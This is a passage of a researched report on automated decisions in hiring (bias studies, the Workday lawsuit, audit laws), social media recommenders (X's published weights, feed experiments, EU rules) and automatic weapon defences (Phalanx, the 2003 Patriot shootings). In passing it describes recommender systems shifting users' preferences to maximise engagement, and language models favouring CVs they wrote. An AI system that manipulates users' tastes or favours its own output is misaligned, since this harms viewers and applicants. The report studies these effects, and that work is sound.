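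Cowgill argues that the recruiters had been biased against these candidates but inconsistent, so they let enough of them through for the model to learn that many did well. If the recruiters had rejected every such candidate, the model would have had no evidence to correct the bias with. This may be why Amazon's tool and Cowgill's had such different results, although Amazon never published enough detail to check.

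In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that language models tend to prefer CVs they wrote themselves, a newer bias that is unrelated to race or sex. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. The four-fifths test would not detect this unless one protected group used the model more than another.

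### Whether recruiters correct a biased recommendation

Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes. Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral or favoured candidates of a particular race. Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice, but when the advice favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

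The participants were online volunteers with no stake in the result, so a recruiter who has to work with the new employee might be more careful. But a recruiter usually sees only one employer's vacancies and has little chance to notice a pattern across thousands of applications. Careful review would not have helped the bookkeeper, because the recruiter never opened her application.

Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but much of the software's influence remained.

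### A field experiment with AI interviewers

The most favourable large study of hiring tools is *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, which tested AI interviews. Working with a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines, they randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with the applicant's score on a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

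AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, raising the share of applicants who got one from 8.7% to 9.7%. They also led to 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the AI interviews would produce worse results.

The transcripts suggest that the improvement came from the AI drawing out more information relevant to the hiring decision. Applicants rated both kinds of interview about equally, and reports of gender discrimination by the interviewer fell by nearly half with the AI. Given the choice, 78% picked the AI. However, about 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and another 7% had technical problems.

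Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a company's own before-and-after figures. It supports using AI to gather information in high-volume hiring, where the questions are fairly standard. It provides little evidence about ranking CVs, because in the experiment people evaluated all the interviews and the AI rejected nobody. It is also unclear how well the results would apply to senior jobs, or to countries where applicants are less willing to talk to an AI. ITPro cites a Pew survey in which two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply for a job via AI.

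### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits over hiring software are rare, partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used it. The most important US case began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies human resources software to thousands of employers. Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them, in several cases hearing back within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

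Workday was not the prospective employer in any of these cases, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue it. Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as the employers' "agent". Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that this was plausible because customers had allegedly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, leaving disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group much more than others without good reason, even if nobody meant it to.

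Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action on 16 May 2025, so other applicants aged 40 and over could learn about the case and join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020 without recommending them. They are covered only if the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

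Workday argued that nobody fitted this description because its software does not recommend or screen out applicants. Lin disagreed, pointing to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that extracts skills from the job posting and the application and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" rating, she wrote, could count as being denied a recommendation. Workday would not be liable for applying criteria that an employer had chosen, because its software would then be no different from a spreadsheet that the employer used to sort applicants by age.

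The order did not find that Workday had discriminated. At that stage the plaintiffs only had to allege plausibly that they had all faced the same practice. Workday had warned that the group could be enormous, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform during the period. That figure includes rejections in which Workday's AI played no part.

The federal government was meanwhile moving away from such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, had supported Mobley's case in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump told the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs can still rely on the theory.

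Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected that argument in March 2026. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in July she refused to let the company appeal the point immediately.

On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law. Workday had argued that the law should not apply to people outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere, but she held that it could, because Workday had allegedly designed and run its tools from its California headquarters. She also let one plaintiff pursue a claim about proxies for illness, such as "medical-related leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In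 Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

Workday calls the claims false. It told ITPro that its tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and that customers keep full control. It also says that its technology uses only job qualifications and that it tests its products for bias. Even if the tools don't make hiring decisions, Mobley's claim could still be true, since a ranking can determine which applications employers read without formally rejecting anyone. A tool that uses only qualifications could also still rely on proxies, because a qualification can reveal someone's age or health.

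In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify much larger classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, their expert found that the gap between the expected and actual rejection rates was more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. The plaintiffs also point out that many rejections arrived quickly, often at night or on weekends, and argue that this suggests automation.

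Such figures make chance an unlikely explanation, but with millions of applications even a small difference can be many standard deviations. The court will need to know how large the gaps are and whether they remain when it compares similar applicants for similar jobs. Rejections at night are also ambiguous, because a knock-out question set by the employer could produce them. Under Lin's reasoning, Workday would not be responsible for those rejections.

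Workday responded on 10 November by opposing the new classes and asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether they applied to the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature or the nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful anyway. Comparing rejection rates by age at the two sets of employers would be much more useful.

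Workday has a stronger argument on age. It says the data contained no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. In her 2025 order, Lin suggested using graduation years in place of ages to find people who might join the case. Graduation years might also allow a statistical test, although many applicants leave them out.

Lin had not ruled on either request by late November 2026 and will hear both on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but the plaintiffs say the cost and complexity would make that unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

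### Rules in New York City, California and the European Union

New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, California mainly extends its existing discrimination law to such software, and the European Union regulates how companies build and use it.

| | New York City | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Independent audit every year | Avoid discrimination and keep records for four years | Manage risks, test, document and supervise |
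| Who has the duty | Employers | Employers and their agents | Developers and employers |
| Includes age and disability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Start | July 2023 | October 2025 | December 2027 |

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring software to publish the ratios used in the four-fifths test for sex, race and combinations of the two. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the software. Employers must also tell applicants about the software at least ten business days before using it. The law applies only if the software replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

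Few employers appear to have decided that New York City's bias-audit law applies to them. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 paper *Null Compliance* and found only 18 published audits. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used a covered tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

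California's rules cover any computational process that makes or helps to make an employment decision, which is broad enough to include hand-written knock-out questions. They do not require an audit, but a company that tests its software for bias can use the testing as evidence in its defence, and one that does no testing may have a weaker defence. Separate privacy rules, which apply to hiring from January 2027, require notice and in some cases a way to opt out when software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from blaming AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

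The EU's AI Act treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively. Employers will have to assign trained staff to that oversight, monitor the system's performance, keep its logs and tell applicants they are using it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Simple knock-out questions probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI, because people set all the rules.

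Until then, applicants in the EU can rely on its data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court has not applied this to hiring, but the reasoning would fit an employer that rejects everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications.

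## Recommendation: choosing what people see

A recommender system is the software that fills a social media feed or a video site's home page. It ranks thousands of items for one person each time that person opens the app, whereas a recruiter's software ranks a few hundred applications for one vacancy. A single bad choice wastes a few seconds of the viewer's time, but these systems make billions of choices a day, and researchers disagree about their combined effect.

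### From millions of items to a few dozen

A large platform can't run its best model on every item for every visitor, so engineers divide the work into stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how YouTube did this with two neural networks. The first handled retrieval, also called candidate generation, cutting millions of videos down to hundreds that might suit the visitor, according to del Río's (2016) lecture slides on the paper. The second, heavier network ranked those that remained.

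Retrieval is fast because the system does most of the calculation in advance. It gives each item a list of numbers learned from past behaviour, and gives the visitor a list of the same length. To compare the two, it multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Suppose a visitor's list is (0.9, 0.1), a cooking video's is (0.8, 0.2) and a football video's is (0.1, 0.9). The cooking video scores 0.74 and the football video 0.18, so the system retrieves the cooking video. Real lists are much longer, and nobody decides in advance that one of the numbers means "cooking".

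The ranking model can afford to use more information, such as who posted an item, how old it is and what the visitor did in the last hour. On most social platforms it predicts how likely the visitor is to take each of several actions. A formula then combines the predictions into a score:

S = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the probability that this visitor will take action i, such as liking the post or replying to it, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives that action. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

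Suppose the candidates are a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's angry post about politics. The numbers are invented, and a like has a weight of 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 2 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Angry post | 5% | 6% | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The photo ranks first until the weight on replies passes 3, and then the angry post ranks first. The predictions about the visitor stay the same, so an employee can change what millions of people see first by editing one number, without retraining anything.

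YouTube's 2016 ranking network had one objective, expected watch time. It did not aim for clicks because a misleading thumbnail attracts people who leave after a few seconds. YouTube trained the network with weighted logistic regression, according to a blog summary of *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, which are the number of clicks divided by the number of times people saw the video and did not click. YouTube weighted each click by the time watched. If a video appears 1,000 times and 20 people click and watch for an average of five minutes, the odds become 100 / 980, or about 0.10. This is close to the average viewing time per appearance, 0.1 minutes, and the approximation works well as long as clicks are rare.

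### The weights that Twitter and X published

Twitter released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major social platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter stored the formula's weights separately from the code because it adjusts them often, and it had already updated the published file once by the time he wrote.

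Twitter became X in July 2023. In January 2026 the company published the code of a new recommender without the weights, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the company added them on 13 August. The 2023 figures for likes, reposts and replies below come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

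| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | not used | 20 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, since doubling every weight would not change the order of posts. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and ten times as much in 2026. The largest positive weight in 2023 was 75, which Social Media Today lists for a reply that the post's author then engages with. In 2026 the largest was 20, for copying a link, which usually means somebody wants to send the post to a friend outside X.

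In X's August release, a post's score rises by 0.5 times the probability that a particular viewer will like it and falls by 234 times the probability that the viewer will report it. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts only about 0.012. Readers of the release soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to its code the next day to explain the mistake.

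Several adjustments follow the sum. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the code with the help of AI, describes them in order. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and no post drops below 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%. The last step spreads out similar posts.

The weights X published show what it rewards, but outsiders still can't calculate which posts a given person would see. The probabilities come from a model trained on private user data, and X supplied only synthetic data for experiments. Narayanan argues that data matter far more than code here, because two different programs trained on the same data will behave more alike than the same program trained on different data. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports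 similar complaints from researchers about the January release.

### Who can overrule a feed

JOPR reports that for each request, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, scores them, keeps 50 and shows 35. Nobody at the company looks at those 35 before they reach the screen, and people could not approve each choice at this speed. A recommender is therefore an acting system, at the far end of the scale of delegation.

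People still intervene in other ways. Engineers change weights and run A/B tests, in which a random share of users gets a new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Moderation rules hide some posts. Viewers can mute an author, press "not interested" or switch to a feed that shows only accounts they follow. On X, the predicted chance that a viewer will press "not interested" weighs heavily in a post's score, with a weight of −43.2. If the model put that chance at 0.5% for our angry post, the score would fall by 0.216.

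All of these controls work on average or after the fact. The viewer chooses which of 35 posts to read, but has no way to object to the loss of a post that the retrieval stage dropped. In an A/B test, engineers can see that a change raised the time people spend in the app, but they will miss harms they did not choose to measure.

### How recommendations shape their own training data

A recommender learns only from people's reactions to the posts it showed them, so it has no data on how they would have reacted to other posts. The bank's loan model had the same kind of gap, but a recommender retrains on the results of its own choices far more often.

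Suppose 6% of viewers would like a newcomer's posts, and the system shows one of the posts to 100 people. There is about a one in seven chance that three or fewer of them will like it. If the system then estimates the appeal at 3% and stops showing the newcomer's posts, it will collect no more data to correct the error. A well-known author with the same bad luck would recover, because thousands more people would see the next post.

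Engineers reduce this problem partly by showing some items whose appeal is uncertain. X can lift one post to around 15th place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. YouTube's engineers trained their 2016 system on all viewing, including videos embedded in other websites, so that it would not learn only from its own recommendations.

People's behavior is also part of the feedback loop. Users follow accounts the feed introduced to them, which changes even the chronological feed they might later switch to. Authors see which posts do well and write more like them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point out that because of these two effects, comparing two feeds at one moment misses some of the algorithm's long-term influence.

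### What engagement ranking selects

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

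The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about that side. Users rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall, but said they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm switched on.

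More recent research on X has reached similar conclusions. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 users about 19 personal values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, because people engage more with what they disagree with, in large part by replying. According to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026), users who said they were Democrats got more ragebait (posts written to provoke anger), but the reason is unclear.

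X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, answered that the finding was out of date. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), he agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, but said that X had given it "a 15x boost" for friends' posts the month before. According to JOPR, the boost in the published code is smaller. The code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large.

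That is still enough to change which post comes first. With X's published weights, the holiday photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. The angry post scores 0.325, or 0.24 after the discount for a stranger, so it comes first. If the friend and the viewer follow each other, the reply weight for the photo rises to 20 and its score to 0.30, which puts it ahead of the angry post. The change does not lower the angry post's score, so a viewer with few friends on X would see little difference. Bier said ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's writer had not noticed a drop.

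### Whether feeds change political attitudes

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Meta, that randomly moved some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. The experiment covered more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

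Guess and colleagues found that people spent much less time on both platforms without the algorithm. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But their political attitudes barely changed, and there was no significant effect on affective polarisation, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for the other.

This result may be partly due to what the experiment compared, but not to small samples, since so many people took part. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study. They estimated that the measures cut the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds by about a quarter. The comparison group therefore saw less untrustworthy news than the algorithm would usually have shown them. The chronological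 feed also changed several things at once, and more untrustworthy content could have offset the benefit of less incivility.

A third possibility is that turning an algorithm off does not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, regardless of which feed they had used before. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports a sample of nearly 5,000. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their opinions, for example on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, while the opinions of those who switched the other way hardly changed.

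The content of the feeds may explain this. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. People who had the algorithm turned on began following conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. Those who had used the algorithm for years had presumably already followed such accounts, so turning it off for a few weeks would change little. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that the researchers had suspected such a lasting effect and had also wanted to do a study without a technology company's involvement.

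The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation or in which party people supported, so they agree with Guess and colleagues on polarisation. They did find an effect on opinions about current issues, but that was on X in 2023, and the company has since replaced the ranking model.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did find an effect on polarisation by changing only one kind of content. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and gave them a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts down for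 some people and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about 2 degrees colder. The researchers compare this with roughly three years of growth in American polarisation, but the confidence intervals run from almost no effect to more than 4 degrees. The first group saw 91% fewer flagged posts and the second only 23% more, so if the effect depended simply on the number of posts, the first group's feelings should have changed much more, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether they did.

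Effects on anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the survey afterwards. The researchers measured attitudes the day after the experiment ended, so the warmer feelings might also have faded later. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their feed, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Results also depend on how long people see a changed feed. Naijia Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a video site and gave viewers either balanced or slanted recommendations from YouTube. The slant changed what people chose to watch but had little detectable effect on their opinions. However, one session on an unfamiliar site differs greatly from years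 of daily use, and nobody has run a randomised experiment that long.

### Serving preferences or changing them

Companies often say that their recommenders give people what they want, and some evidence supports this. Milli and colleagues cite several studies in which YouTube viewers reached extreme channels mainly through subscriptions and links from other sites. When Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm from Facebook and Instagram, people used both less, as one would expect if the algorithm had been serving them well.

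However, Gauthier and colleagues show that the feed can also shape people's choices. Someone who follows an activist after seeing him in the algorithmic feed will look, in next year's data, like a person who always wanted his posts. Records of what people follow and click therefore can't show whether the preference or the feed's influence came first. Only experiments that change the feed can.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some systems to change users' preferences. Suppose varied posts get 0.30 clicks each, every month. Outrage posts get only 0.25 in the first month, but they change the viewer's tastes, so similar posts get 0.40 in the second and third. A system that scores each post by its next click picks the varied posts. One trained to maximise clicks over three months picks outrage posts, because their monthly rates add up to 1.05, compared with 0.90 for varied posts.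 This can happen without anyone intending it. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that such incentives can lead a system to shift the preferences of simulated users.

X's formula scores one viewing at a time, so it does not directly favor the outrage. Engineers could still introduce that incentive if they test many sets of weights for several weeks and keep whichever brings people back most often. They may then select weights that change people's tastes without measuring the change. Companies rarely publish such tests, so we don't know whether this happens.

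A recommender can also fail to serve people even if it doesn't change them. In the Twitter study, people's behaviour didn't match what they said they wanted. Milli and colleagues rebuilt each person's feed from the tweets they said they wanted to see. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility largely fixed this problem. The test had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might get different results.

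### Recommenders built like language models

For years, engineers improved rankers by adding hand-made inputs, such as the number of cooking videos a person had watched that week. Newer systems treat the person's history as a sequence of actions and predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next piece of a text. Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta described such a "generative recommender" in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024). They reported that their largest version, with 1.5 trillion parameters, improved results by 12.4% in a live A/B test. Older recommenders tended to stop improving as training compute increased, but Zhai's team found that the quality of theirs kept rising, as it does for language models.

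OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, combines retrieval and ranking in one model. It first gives each video a short code, with similar videos getting codes that begin alike. Three positions with 1,000 possible symbols each, for instance, allow a billion codes. The model then generates the codes of the videos to show next, one symbol at a time, without scoring a long list of candidates. A further stage of reinforcement learning makes it more likely to choose videos that a separate model rates highly.

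In a 2025 technical report, Kuaishou said that OneRec raised time spent in its main app by 0.54%, and in a lighter version by 1.24%. For someone who watches for two hours a day, 0.54% is about 39 seconds. The company reported a larger gain in cost, with OneRec costing about a tenth as much to run as the system it replaced. These are Kuaishou's own measurements, and time spent is an imperfect guide to what people value, as the Twitter study found.

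X's new ranker, Phoenix, keeps the two stages. X describes it as a "Grok-based transformer", after the language model made by its sister company xAI. Phoenix uses Grok's design but learns from users' past actions, rather than having a chatbot read and judge each post. No figure comparable to Meta's or Kuaishou's appears to be public.

Models that do read the content are also coming to feeds. Elon Musk, who owns X, said in 2025 that Grok would read every post and watch every video on the platform to match them with users. This would help new authors, because a model that understands a post can match it with users before anyone has reacted to it. A company could also write its objective in words. The eight attitudes in Piccardi's experiment are an early example, and a browser extension from the team that studied personal values reorders a feed by the values its user states. Someone has to decide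 which attitudes or values count, a choice that is easier to see than a weight of 13.5 and likely to be more controversial.

### Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union regulates recommenders mainly through its Digital Services Act. All but the smallest platforms must explain in their terms of service which factors matter most in their recommendations, and why. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

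- They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use a profile of the user.
- Every year they must assess the risks that their service creates, for example to elections, children or mental health, and reduce them, if necessary by changing the recommender. An independent auditor checks their compliance.
- They must give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks.

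The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The evidence only partly supports the duty to offer a feed without profiling. The duty gives people a choice, and chronological feeds reduce the time they spend on a platform. But the experiments by Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people who switch will keep following the accounts they followed under the algorithm. Few people change a default setting, and platforms can make switching tedious. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember users' choice of feed, after the Dutch group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app.

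The Commission's enforcement began with violations easier to prove than harm from ranking. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertisement archive and obstacles to researchers seeking public data. Without easy access to such data, outside experiments on X's feed have had to rely on browser extensions and recruited volunteers. In January 2026 the Commission extended an older investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender, including the switch to a Grok-based system.

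The following month the Commission went further with TikTok, saying in preliminary findings that the app's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations were addictive, and that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm to users, especially children. It suggested that the company might have to change the basic design of the service, including the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings, which are not a final decision. To defend a final decision in court, the Commission would have to show that the company failed to assess and reduce the risk. That is easier than proving how much harm the recommendations cause, which experiments have so far determined only for politics and only over a few months.

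## Weapons: automatic defences and AI-assisted targeting

Recommenders act without approval because people could never check billions of choices a day. Similarly, navies began letting ships' guns fire automatically at incoming missiles around 1980 because there was too little time for people to approve each shot. Crews can switch these guns off. Newer software helps military staff find and choose targets on land. People still approve each strike, but they may have little time or information to challenge the software's suggestions.

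### How Phalanx decides to fire

After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in 1967, other navies started looking for a last line of defence. The US Navy chose Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radars, and put it into service in 1980.

Because the Earth is curved, a radar 15 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 84 seconds later. Longer-range defences engage it first. Phalanx covers roughly the last mile, which the missile crosses in about five seconds, so an officer who took five seconds to confirm the target would be too late.

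In automatic mode, Phalanx works through the whole sequence alone:

1. A search radar detects an object and measures its position, speed and course.
2. The computer compares these with fixed criteria, such as whether the object is fast enough to be a missile and is heading for the ship.
3. If the object meets the criteria, a second radar tracks it and the computer predicts where it will be when the shells arrive. A shell takes about a second to travel a kilometre, and the missile moves 300 metres in that time.
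4. The gun fires. The radar follows the shells as well as the missile, and the computer shifts the aim to close the gap between them.

The last step is a feedback loop like the one in an autopilot, and engineers wrote all the rules by hand. The gun operates under human supervision because the crew decides when to turn on automatic mode and can order the gun to stop. In practice, the important human decision comes earlier, when somebody judges that the surrounding sea and sky are clear enough to let the gun fire without further orders.

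Phalanx cannot tell friend from enemy. During a 1989 exercise, the gun on USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some rounds struck another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. In the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate Jarrett's Phalanx fired at chaff, metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse missiles, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Both times the software correctly applied its rules, which covered threats to the gun's own ship but not whatever lay behind the target.

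Keeping an automatic defensive gun switched off can be more dangerous than leaving it on. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, whose Phalanx gun was on standby, and 37 sailors died. Officials told CNN that in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

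The US Army's Patriot system defends a much larger area, usually with many friendly aircraft in it. Its computer classifies objects on its radar, for example as aircraft or ballistic missiles, by their speed, height and path. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire at missiles automatically.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. The UK Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. Patriot had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were generic and broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its transponder had lost power. Some of the battery's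 communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could get less information from other units.

The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

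Within days, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned that a radar had locked on to him fired at the source, which turned out to be a Patriot. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified his jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit's commander ordered the launchers to be made ready while the crew was still assessing the threat. The system was set to fire automatically, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

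The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in 2005. It found that electronic identification of friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that Patriot units had too little information from other sensors. It also criticised the "largely automatic" way crews operated the system, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war they were fighting. The board recommended more operator involvement.

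Coalition sorties far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, which helps to explain the deaths. According to the board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles, nearly half the number of real ones. A false alarm rate that is tolerable during a mass attack can therefore be deadly when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

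Giving operators more control does not help much unless they can use it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at monitoring a system that is nearly always right. He thought crews needed far deeper training before anyone could count on them to catch its mistakes.

### From simulated dogfights to uncrewed fighters

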